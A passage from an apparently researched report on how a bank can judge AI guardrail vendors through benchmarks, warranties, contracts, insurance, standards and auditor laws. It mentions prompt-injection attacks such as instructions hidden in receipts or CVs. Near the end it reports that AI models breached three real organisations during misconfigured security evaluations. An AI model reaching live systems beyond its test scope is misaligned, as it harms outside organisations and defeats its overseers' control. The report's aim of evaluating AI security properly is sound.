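Lakera, the vendor behind PINT, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on the b3 benchmark, also released in October 2025. The benchmark freezes an AI agent at the moment when an attack could reach the model and tests only the model's next response, so the complete agent does not have to run every time. The researchers scored some 30 models using attacks selected from about 194,000 that players of Lakera's hacking game had supplied. Models that reasoned at length before answering tended to be more secure, while larger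 models were not reliably safer than smaller ones.

The government partner and the published method make b3 more credible than a vendor's ranking of its own products. Lakera also had no guardrail in the comparison, so it couldn't rank its own product first. It still had an interest in the result, because a finding that every model is vulnerable helps sell guardrails. The attacks came from people playing Lakera's game and may differ from what thieves would try against a bank.

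Both benchmarks test models, but the bank is choosing a guardrail and may already have picked the assistant's model. The benchmarks could help it choose a model that resists instructions hidden in a receipt, but they don't measure how well the guardrail works with that model or what an attacker could still do under the $50 refund limit.

### Who owns the testers

Several companies that tested AI systems or published comparisons now belong to larger firms with products to sell.

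| Company | Buyer | Year of the deal | Its part in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | automated tests of AI models |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | red-teaming tools and a free detector that others use as a yardstick |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | PINT, and b3 with the AI Security Institute |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | 2025 | red teaming, and rankings of models by security |
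| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 2026 | a widely used open-source tool for testing AI applications |

Most of these companies had a commercial interest in the results even before they were acquired. Lakera sold a guardrail when it wrote PINT, and CalypsoAI sold one when it ranked models. Their new owners have more to gain. Check Point sells firewalls and other security products to companies that may also read Lakera's comparisons, so a poor result for a rival's guardrail could now help Check Point sell those products as well as Lakera's guardrail. A new owner can also stop publishing a benchmark, or decline to update it when its own product falls behind.

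OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, raises a different problem, because OpenAI would own a tool that companies might use to compare its models with competitors' models. Promptfoo's open-source code gives buyers some protection, since anyone can inspect the attacks or continue an independent version. But few buyers would notice if the tool gained new attacks that worked better on competitors' models, and maintaining an independent version takes people and money.

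Because Palo Alto Networks owns both a red-teaming tool and a guardrail, it also has an obvious product to recommend when the tool finds weaknesses, as in Schulhoff's sales story. Owning both lets the same engineers learn from the attacks and improve the filter. This is reasonable for finding and fixing weaknesses, but the buyer should have someone else measure whether the fix worked.

Consolidation also affects independent laboratories. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point make firewalls that NSS Labs rates, and they now own AI security companies whose products a laboratory might want to test. F5 helped develop the NSS Labs white papers after buying CalypsoAI. As fewer companies own more of the products, a laboratory risks more by offending one of them, because one company's refusal could remove several products from its next report. Buyers could reduce that risk by paying for part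 of the test on condition that the laboratory publishes every result. They could do so through a shared fund, like the one five banks could use for a trial.

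## Contracts, warranties, insurance and false-claims enforcement

A buyer who cannot measure a product's quality can ask the vendor to pay if the product fails. The vendor might promise this in a warranty, arrange it through an insurer, or sign a contract that lets the buyer cancel and get a refund. A regulator can also act against a vendor that made false claims. Any of these may compensate the buyer, but they help it choose a product only if vendors of worse products expect to pay more.

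### When a warranty separates good products from bad

A warranty costs a vendor nothing until the product fails, whereas a certificate costs money up front whether or not the product works. The same warranty is therefore cheaper for a vendor with a good product. Economists call a warranty a signal because buyers can infer quality from a vendor's willingness to offer one.

In the lemons example, convincing buyers that a guardrail was good was worth $20,000 per sale to a good vendor and $80,000 to a bad one. Suppose contracts run for a year and either vendor can offer a warranty that pays $1 million after a successful attack. For only the good vendor to gain by offering it, the good vendor must expect to pay less than $20,000 per customer and the bad one more than $80,000. The yearly chance of a payout must therefore be below 2% for the good product and above 8% for the bad one.

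Exclusions can make a warranty useless as a signal of quality without changing its advertised amount. If they leave a 0.1% yearly chance of a payout, a $1 million warranty costs the vendor an average of $1,000 per customer per year. Even if a bad product were ten times as likely to trigger a payout, its vendor would pay an average of only $10,000 to gain $80,000. Both vendors would offer the warranty, so it would not help the buyer tell them apart.

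### What security warranties have covered

Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties* (2020), examined 15 contracts for conventional security products. Ten only promised to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered the consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four of those paid for costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and the fifth paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties. Under such terms, the bank could not recover compensation it owed to a customer whose transactions its assistant had revealed.

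The exclusions varied widely. A backup provider would not pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring firm paid only for attacks by "APTs" (advanced, persistent attackers), although ordinary attackers are presumably easier to detect. Most contracts also required the buyer to maintain the product properly, without defining proper maintenance. One required the buyer to give up the ability to change the product's settings.

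Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties transfer too little risk to repair the market, but they don't dismiss the warranties as marketing tricks. The fine print is useful because the vendor has to state what it won't stand behind. For example, a firm that reviewed source code refused to cover vulnerabilities unknown at the time. Similarly, if a guardrail warranty covered only published attacks, the bank would know not to count on protection against new ones.

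The evidence that warranties identify better products is weak. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) lists 14 vendors that announced warranties between 2014 and 2023 and compares 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and servers. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant if every rating counts as a separate observation, but only five products had a warranty, so a few well-liked companies could account for it. Woods acknowledges that ratings also reflect things like customer service.

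Payout records are hard to interpret too. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it introduced its warranty. An excellent product would produce the same record, but Coalition, which sells a competing form of cover, calls it proof that such warranties are largely marketing. If 1,000 customers had held the warranty throughout (an invented figure), the rule of three would put each customer's yearly chance of a payout below about 0.08%, close to the chance in the example. To know whether the warranty signalled quality, a buyer would also need to know how often a poor product would have led to payouts on the same terms.

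Claims also require agreement about what went wrong. Woods notes that investigators often cannot trace a breach to a single cause. If fraudsters obtained refunds from the bank's assistant, the guardrail vendor could blame the bank for giving the assistant too much power, and might be right.

### Clauses that forbid testing or publication

Some vendors have used contracts to keep test results private. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet from Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. Network Associates had apparently refused permission for the review. After Gauntlet did poorly, the company protested and quoted a notice printed on its disks, which barred customers from publishing reviews or disclosing benchmark results without its consent.

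New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company and won in January 2003 on narrow grounds (*People v. Network Associates, Inc*, FindLaw). The notice called its terms "rules and regulations", but the licence agreement in the box stated that it was the entire contract and contained no such terms, so customers could think that some law prohibited reviews. The judge banned the notice and ordered the company to tell the attorney general 30 days before using any similar restriction. She did not set a penalty because nobody had yet counted the copies sold.

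The ruling did not make such clauses illegal in general, as three lawyers pointed out in FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003). They also describe a 2002 amendment to a model state law on software contracts, which would have let users discuss widely available software publicly. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law, and critics thought the amendment might not protect customers who negotiate their own licences, as many buyers of AI security products do.

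Vendors argue that reviewers may test an old version or the wrong product. This does happen, and the dispute over CrowdStrike's Falcon was partly about configuration. But a right to check the reviewer's setup would solve that problem without a right to stop publication. Network Associates moved towards this when it replaced the notice with a request that testers first contact it to confirm they had the current version.

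EFF (2005), a digital rights group, found that many agreements for database software still banned public comparisons after the case. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* forbid customers to publish benchmarks or performance information about its products, though Cognition sells AI coding agents, not security products.

Terms differ among AI security vendors. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which covers its AI red-teaming service, allows customers to use their results internally. They need Mindgard's consent to disclose even a summary to outsiders, unless the law requires it or someone needs the results to fix a problem. Mindgard also owns the results. A bank that signed these standard terms would need permission to show other banks how its own assistant had failed.

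Mindgard has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a full report could reveal its attacks to competitors and guardrail vendors. A narrower clause could protect the attacks while still letting the customer share success rates.

Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) does not list benchmarking among its restrictions, but it prohibits customers from disclosing "any data contained in the Platform" to outsiders, which could conceivably include test scores. Under the same terms, the vendor does not indemnify the customer during a pilot, and the pilot becomes a commercial licence when it ends. Mindgard provides trial access "as is" and can end it at any time. A buyer should therefore negotiate the right to test and share results before the trial starts.

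### Contract terms a buyer can ask for

The table lists terms the bank could propose to the vendor of guardrail B, which blocked 368 of 400 attacks in the trial and flagged 12 of 4,000 harmless messages.

| Term | Proposal for guardrail B | Allowance for the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retesting and publication | The bank may test at any time and share the results, with the date and version | Ten working days to check the setup and add a comment, but no veto |
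| Notice of changes | The vendor reports every change to the model, filter or rules | Notice can follow an urgent fix by one working day |
| Operating threshold | Both agreed rates apply at the same threshold, which the contract states | The vendor may propose a new threshold after a retest |
| Exit | The bank may leave with a full refund of the year's fee if B blocks fewer than 356 of 400 new attacks or flags more than 20 of 4,000 harmless messages | Both limits leave room for bad luck |

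The contract needs both a block rate and a false-alarm rate, because a vendor that promised only to block 89% of attacks could meet that promise by making the filter stricter, leaving the bank to deal with the false alarms.

The limits must also be looser than the trial results. If B still blocks 92% of attacks on average, it would score below 368 by chance in nearly half of all retests. With the limit at 356, it would fail about 1% of the time, while a product whose true rate had fallen to 85% would fail about 99% of the time. The limit on false alarms adds roughly another 1% risk that an unchanged product fails. Four retests a year would raise that risk to about 10%, so the contract could require a second failed test before the bank may leave.

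This exit clause may be a better signal than a $1 million warranty. If the fee is $100,000, one retest costs a vendor with an unchanged product about $2,500 on average and the vendor of the 85% product about $99,000. Those figures meet the condition for separating good vendors from bad. The parties also don't have to establish what caused a breach, because the refund depends on a test result. But the clause works only if the bank runs the test and gets its money back. Under Mindgard's standard terms, customers normally pay in advance and fixed-term subscriptions renew for a year unless someone cancels 30 days before the end, so a right to leave without a refund could be worth little.

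A vendor could fairly object that the bank might write harder attacks next time. To check, the bank can run both the old and new attacks against a free detector whose version it has frozen. If that detector also does much worse on the new set, the attacks have probably become harder. A small buyer may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms, although several small buyers could ask for the same ones.

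### AIUC-1 and the insurance tied to it

Insurance now provides something close to a warranty for AI agents. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard for systems that act on a user's behalf. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced the first policy tied to AIUC-1 certification, for ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents. Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, received the certification in August 2026. Stan's *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (2026) reports that customers of a certified agent get cover through Lloyd's of London against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

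AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, including controls on what an agent may do and quarterly testing by outside red teams. Auditors examine documents and other evidence. Schellman was the first firm to do these audits, and BSI also offers the certificate through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that a group of more than 250 security leaders from large companies backs the standard. This probably gives potential buyers more of a voice than they had in the laboratories' comment periods.

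But AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor chooses the auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which collected fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

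AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. The strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose certifying a bad agent brings AIUC $50,000 a year in fees and commission and adds $200,000 a year to expected claims. If AIUC bears 10% of the claims, it pays $20,000 and still gains $30,000 by certifying the agent. It would lose money only if it bore more than 25%. The cover runs through Lloyd's, a market in which other insurers can carry the risk, so a buyer should ask how much of it AIUC keeps.

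The vendor also has some control over the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data connections to submit. He advises buyers to check that these and the model version match what they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly retest. The bank would also need the policy's limit, exclusions and duties, as it would for a warranty. A certificate for a supplier's standard agent may not cover an assistant that the bank has given the power to issue refunds.

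### Insurers as informed buyers

Insurance could help buyers because an insurer has its own money at risk and sees far more incidents than any one customer. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that safer AI systems could earn better insurance terms, as cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes do. Buyers could then use the price of cover to judge quality.

An insurer could learn which guardrails work by comparing its customers' claims. Suppose it covers 2,000 companies, half with guardrail A and half with B, and the yearly chance of a claim is 2% with A and 4% with B. It would expect 20 claims from A's customers and 40 from B's, enough to suspect a difference after one year. A single company using B would expect one claim in 25 years. But if the chances were 0.1% and 0.2%, the insurer would expect only one claim and two, which would tell it almost nothing. Even a clear difference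 could arise because careful companies prefer A, and it would describe last year's versions of the guardrails.

AI has almost no claims record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies the lack of data on the frequency and size of losses as the obstacle to pricing. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, names information asymmetry among the main reasons that generative AI is hard to insure. AIUC tries to fill the gap with tests, and says that ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. But simulations cannot show how often criminals will attempt an attack or how much each success will cost. An attack that works 2% of the time would succeed on average once every five years if criminals tried it ten times a year, and 200 times a year if they tried it 10,000 times.

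Other insurers have narrowed their cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a new standard form from ISO, which writes policy wording for American insurers, let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Advertising injury includes libel, so the exclusion could matter if the bank's assistant defamed someone. Wrongful refunds would normally fall under other policies, such as crime or cyber insurance. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that some insurers have also added "absolute" AI exclusions to policies for company directors and professional services.

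AIUC's study *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in policies that neither include nor exclude it. AIUC profits if companies worry about this, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and a way to sell new products. Insurers' AI exclusions are better evidence that they see an exposure, since excluding a risk loses them some business. The exclusions don't show that insurers can tell a good guardrail from a bad one, and an insurer that could would have less reason to exclude everyone.

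Specialist cover is also growing. In February Chaucer and Armilla (2026) launched a combined AI and cyber policy with separate AI liability limits of $25 million or more per organisation. The AI part covers wrong outputs, underperforming models and agents' actions when no cyberattack has occurred, while the cyber part covers breaches. Prompt injection does not seem to fit clearly under either part, because an attacker causes the loss without breaking into anything. The policy has rules for dividing mixed losses, and the bank should ask how they would apply to a refund redirected by text in a forged receipt.

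### The Evolv case

Regulators can also act against vendors for false claims, though usually after buyers have signed. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanners protect buildings rather than AI systems, but their buyers faced a similar problem because a missed weapon usually leaves no trace.

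The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had advertised scanners that avoided this trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, but setting an AI guardrail's threshold involves the same trade-off.

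The settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its detection, false alarms or test results. Similar terms could cover a guardrail vendor's claims, though an absolute promise such as "detects all weapons" is much easier to disprove than a high score on a test the vendor designed. Evolv would also have to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Most customers were in multi-year deals, so this would give some schools a way out that their contracts did not.

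The remedy looks like a weak deterrent. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that it included no fine and no admission of guilt. Evolv's main loss was therefore the contracts that schools chose to cancel, and one customer said he would keep his scanners and hoped to buy more. He may have been satisfied with them, or he may have had no better way to judge them than before. PYMNTS quotes Evolv as saying it was pleased that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

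The settlement also gave no right to cancel to customers who signed after the June 2023 cut-off. For example, according to Government Technology, Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating.

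## Public standards and accredited auditors

A regulator helped Evolv's customers only after they had signed contracts. Public bodies can also act before a sale by defining the terms used in advertisements, vetting the people who do the testing, publishing the results, and using their own large orders to make vendors accept conditions.

A vendor is more likely to agree to an outside test when the buyers requiring it bring in more money. Suppose a test would cost a guardrail vendor $300,000, and the vendor makes $30,000 a year on a bank's contract. The vendor will refuse if the bank requires the test. It would probably agree if the same demand came from a group of public agencies worth $1.2 million a year to it, and if the agencies published the result, the bank could read it for free. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments use their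 purchasing in this way for the most advanced AI models. Existing standards and laws deal more with terminology and testers than with results or purchasing.

### ETSI's standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is the closest thing to a common standard for securing AI systems in use. ETSI (2025) announced the first version, the technical specification TS 104 223, in April of that year. It has 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, it grew out of a code of practice from the UK government and guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA.

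The successor, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Companies have to follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires an organisation that deploys an AI system to test it beforehand, with support from the developer, but only recommends that the organisation use independent testers with the right skills and that the developer share its own findings. An organisation that works with an outside provider must carry out due diligence, but ETSI only recommends that it ensure the provider follows the standard.

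The bank could therefore meet the testing requirement by having two engineers try fifty prompts in an afternoon. The standard doesn't specify which attacks to run, how many tries to allow, what counts as a success or what result would be good enough. ETSI leaves assessment to a companion document, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. ETSI lists that document among references that may be useful but aren't required for conformance.

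The shared definitions are of limited help, because a buyer and a vendor could both use ETSI's vocabulary and still mean different products. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction as a risk specific to AI, but defines neither prompt injection nor red teaming. Its provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) as examples of attacks to consider. All three concern training data, so they matter more to the company that trains a model than to a bank that rents one. ETSI defines guardrails as "predefined constraints or rules", which fits a cap on refunds better than a detector that has learned from examples.

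Other provisions are more useful to the bank. Organisations must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and must assess the risk of those permissions. The $50 limit on automatic refunds is one way to restrict them. Organisations must also log what users and the system do. They must re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, so a developer's published score is not enough alone. ETSI also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies, much as David C argued about prompt injection.

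A bank can make a standard's recommendation binding by writing it into a contract. It could copy the clause on independent testers into its agreement with a guardrail vendor, change "should" to "shall", and add the number of attacks and the limits for passing. A vendor can hardly call wording from a public standard unusual, which spares a small buyer some argument.

### NIST's drafts and the EU AI Act

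NIST's recent drafts, the TEVV-Athlon framework and CAISI's guidance on automated benchmarks, explain how to plan and run an evaluation. They don't require companies to run one, and neither sets a pass mark for a guardrail. A bank could take the duty to test from ETSI and the method from NIST, but it would still have to choose its own thresholds.

The EU AI Act is binding law. As passed in 2024, it requires a company to test a high-risk AI system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change what it does. Defining the metrics in advance is sensible, for the same reasons that the bank should write its pass criteria before a trial, but the company still chooses the metrics and thresholds itself.

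The Act relies on harmonised standards for technical detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. These standards have been slow to arrive, and Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, wrote its *Conformity assessment guideline* as a non-binding aid for companies waiting for them. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules. *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, calls it a central pillar of the Act. For most uses on the high-risk list, though, the company carries out the assessment itself.

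The list also leaves out much of what AI security vendors sell. It includes software that filters job applications, so the maker of the recruiter's CV reader would have to show that the system can withstand attacks such as instructions hidden in a CV. It also includes a bank's model for judging whether a person can repay a loan. The refund assistant probably isn't on the list, and neither is a guardrail sold on its own. The Act may still affect guardrails indirectly, because if the maker of the CV reader buys one to meet its duties, it has a legal reason to ask the vendor for evidence.

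That customer has more time than it expected. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act before the high-risk duties began. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but that duty covers the model, not the filter a bank puts in front of it.

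### The UK's plan for assurance firms

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but the roadmap calls the quality of what these companies sell "currently unclear". Some certificates for assurance skills exist, but their quality is hard for buyers to judge, and none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

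A certifier checks a company, and an accreditor checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial. A single buyer could not do the accreditor's job, because it would have to watch a certifier at work with many clients. But a certificate only informs buyers about what it covers. UKAS is developing accreditation for certifiers that use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a guardrail vendor could be well managed and hold an accredited certificate while selling a filter that misses half the attacks.

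The government considered accrediting assurance firms, certifying the processes they use (such as a bias audit), and certifying or registering the individuals who do the work. It chose to begin with individuals because it judged the market too immature for the other two. The roadmap did not cover certifying AI products. The plan might therefore help the bank choose a red team, but it won't help the bank choose between guardrails A and B.

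Starting with people rather than procedures makes some sense when nobody agrees on the right process, because a good tester can adapt in ways a certified procedure can't. But it does less to address incentives. The tester in China whose boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win did not lack skill. A professional code might give such a tester grounds to refuse, particularly if testers could lose their licence for breaking it, but the code planned here is voluntary.

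A consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began work in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). In its first year, it is due to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

The information map addresses cases where the client has information the assurance firm lacks, the reverse of a guardrail sale. Assurance firms told the government that clients often withhold information the firms need because they worry about trade secrets, put delivery first, or don't know which documents matter. A red team hired by the bank could face the same problem if nobody gives it the assistant's instructions or list of permissions. The roadmap suggests secure environments where an auditor can examine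 a system without taking any information away, and the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and OpenMined.

### Auditor laws in California and Illinois

On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about the people who audit AI. The first creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them. The law defines these organisations as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so, so the state will in effect choose who may define a good evaluation.

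Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency judges whether the applicants are competent and independent, but it won't define a good evaluation itself. An earlier draft of the law, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have set up a commission on AI standards and included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", but the final law contains neither. An assessor may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result.

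SB 813 does not require any developer or user of AI to hire one of these organisations, and it specifies that the state endorses no AI system. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a guardrail that runs on a trained model, so a vendor could have its product assessed. The strongest reason to do so may be that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The bank would want to know which metrics the assessor had proposed. The law helps a little by requiring each organisation to send the state an annual summary of its methods.

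The companion law applies to auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Red teaming that a bank orders for its own purposes would usually not be covered.

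Several of AB 1405's rules would be worth copying into a private contract all the same:

- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system they designed or operated for the client.
- Nobody may audit an employer they left within the past 12 months if they had a material part in what the audit covers.
- The report has to list whatever was in scope but went unassessed, and any material gaps in evidence or access.
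- Auditors must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

The ban on evaluating one's own work would stop a vendor from installing a guardrail and then auditing it. It might not stop the sale Schulhoff describes, in which the vendor first runs a test with alarming results and then sells the guardrail. A separate rule bars auditors with a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. That rule might cover a firm hoping to sell the remedy, but this will remain uncertain until the agency or a court decides.

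Registration matters mainly because an auditor can lose it. Suppose an auditor could make an extra $100,000 by going easy on a client. A bank that found out could stop hiring the auditor, but losing perhaps $30,000 a year isn't enough to deter the firm. Removal from the registry would end all the firm's covered audits, worth say $1 million. Leniency would then lose the firm money on average if the chance of removal were above 10%.

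It may be hard to reach 10%. The law requires the auditor to give its report to the company under audit but doesn't require anyone to publish it, so few outsiders will be able to notice a lenient audit. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain. AB 1405 protects them from retaliation and lets any member of the public report misconduct. These provisions are probably the most important part of the law for anyone who relies on an audit without seeing it.

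Illinois has gone further, but with far fewer companies. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California and New York also regulate frontier developers but don't require such audits.

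According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the part of the law about frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This is far better access than any guardrail buyer gets.

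But the developer writes the framework. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, though the auditor may be much less able to judge whether they were the right tests. NSS Labs' plan to test each guardrail against the features its vendor advertises has the same weakness. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices. Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but in late 2025 the UK government still described technical standards for AI assurance as under development.

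A bank would learn little about refund fraud from any of this, because the definition of catastrophic risk in the version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website starts with death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* and other coverage describe commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Some signatories also sell or publish guardrails, but the reported commitments are about how the companies govern themselves.

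| Instrument | Written by | Explains how to test? | Binding? | Reaches a guardrail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standards body | no, only that testing must happen | no, unless a law or contract adopts it | yes, as part of a system |
| NIST drafts | US government institute | yes | no | yes, if an evaluator applies them |
| EU AI Act | EU legislature | leaves most of it to standards | yes, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | only through a high-risk system |
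| UK roadmap | UK government | no | no | no, it covers assurance providers |
| California SB 813 | state legislature | assessors propose their own methods | no | yes, if a vendor volunteers |
| California AB 1405 | state legislature | points to industry standards where they exist | yes, on auditors from 2029 | only if state law makes its controls necessary |
| Illinois SB 315 | state legislature | points to auditing standards | yes, with audits from 2028 | no, large frontier developers only |
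| White House accord | US government and six companies | not in the reported terms | no | not in the reported terms |

### Outside evaluators of AI developers

The Illinois audits belong to a market where the buyer knows more than the seller. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator knows far more than the evaluator about the system being tested, whereas the bank knows less about a guardrail than the company selling it. The people who rely on the result, such as customers, insurers and governments, are usually not party to the contract.

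Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of frontier AI use only public information and public products. Developers that allow deeper access do so under private contracts, and they can strongly influence the timing, the scope and whether the findings are published. Outsiders may then never learn that an evaluator softened or withheld a bad result. Control over publication gives the developer much the same advantage that a vendor has when it can withdraw from a laboratory's comparison after seeing its score.

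An evaluator will also find it hard to check that it has the right system. The bank can compare a guardrail on trial with an ordinary subscription, but an evaluator testing a model before release has no commercial version to compare it with.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to express how much an audit relies on the developer's word. At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole company. They take less for granted at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for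 the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The levels apply to developers, but the same idea would improve almost any certificate the bank reads. For example, an AIUC-1 certificate would be easier to interpret if it recorded which facts the auditor had checked and which the auditor had accepted from the vendor. AB 1405's required statement of limitations provides some of this information.

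Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves, instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. They would make companies disclose financial ties and use standard terms of engagement, so that no company could shop for a friendly auditor. They propose a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which might gain work if governments adopted the plan. The paper states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Its account of developers' influence over assessments is believable partly because organisations that depend on assessment contracts have little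 to gain from complaining about their clients.

Knowledgeable buyers can still end up with unsound tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

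Few organisations know more about testing AI models than Anthropic, yet some of its tests let models reach live systems. The breaches show that an expert can accept an evaluation without noticing a serious fault in how it was built, though they don't show that the test scores were wrong. A bank with no experts should expect to miss more. Before a red team starts work on the refund assistant, the bank's own engineers should confirm that the test copy can't reach real accounts or other companies' systems, which they can do without knowing anything about jailbreaks.

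### Checklists, committees and costs

Critics of standards often predict that companies will satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list the risk of a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent challenges. A company could satisfy ETSI's testing provision by running fifty prompts in an afternoon. A checklist is still useful as a baseline because it catches companies that do nothing at all, but compliance isn't evidence that one guardrail is better than another. To compare guardrails, an assessor has to be free to try something the company didn't expect, as in the adaptive part of a trial.

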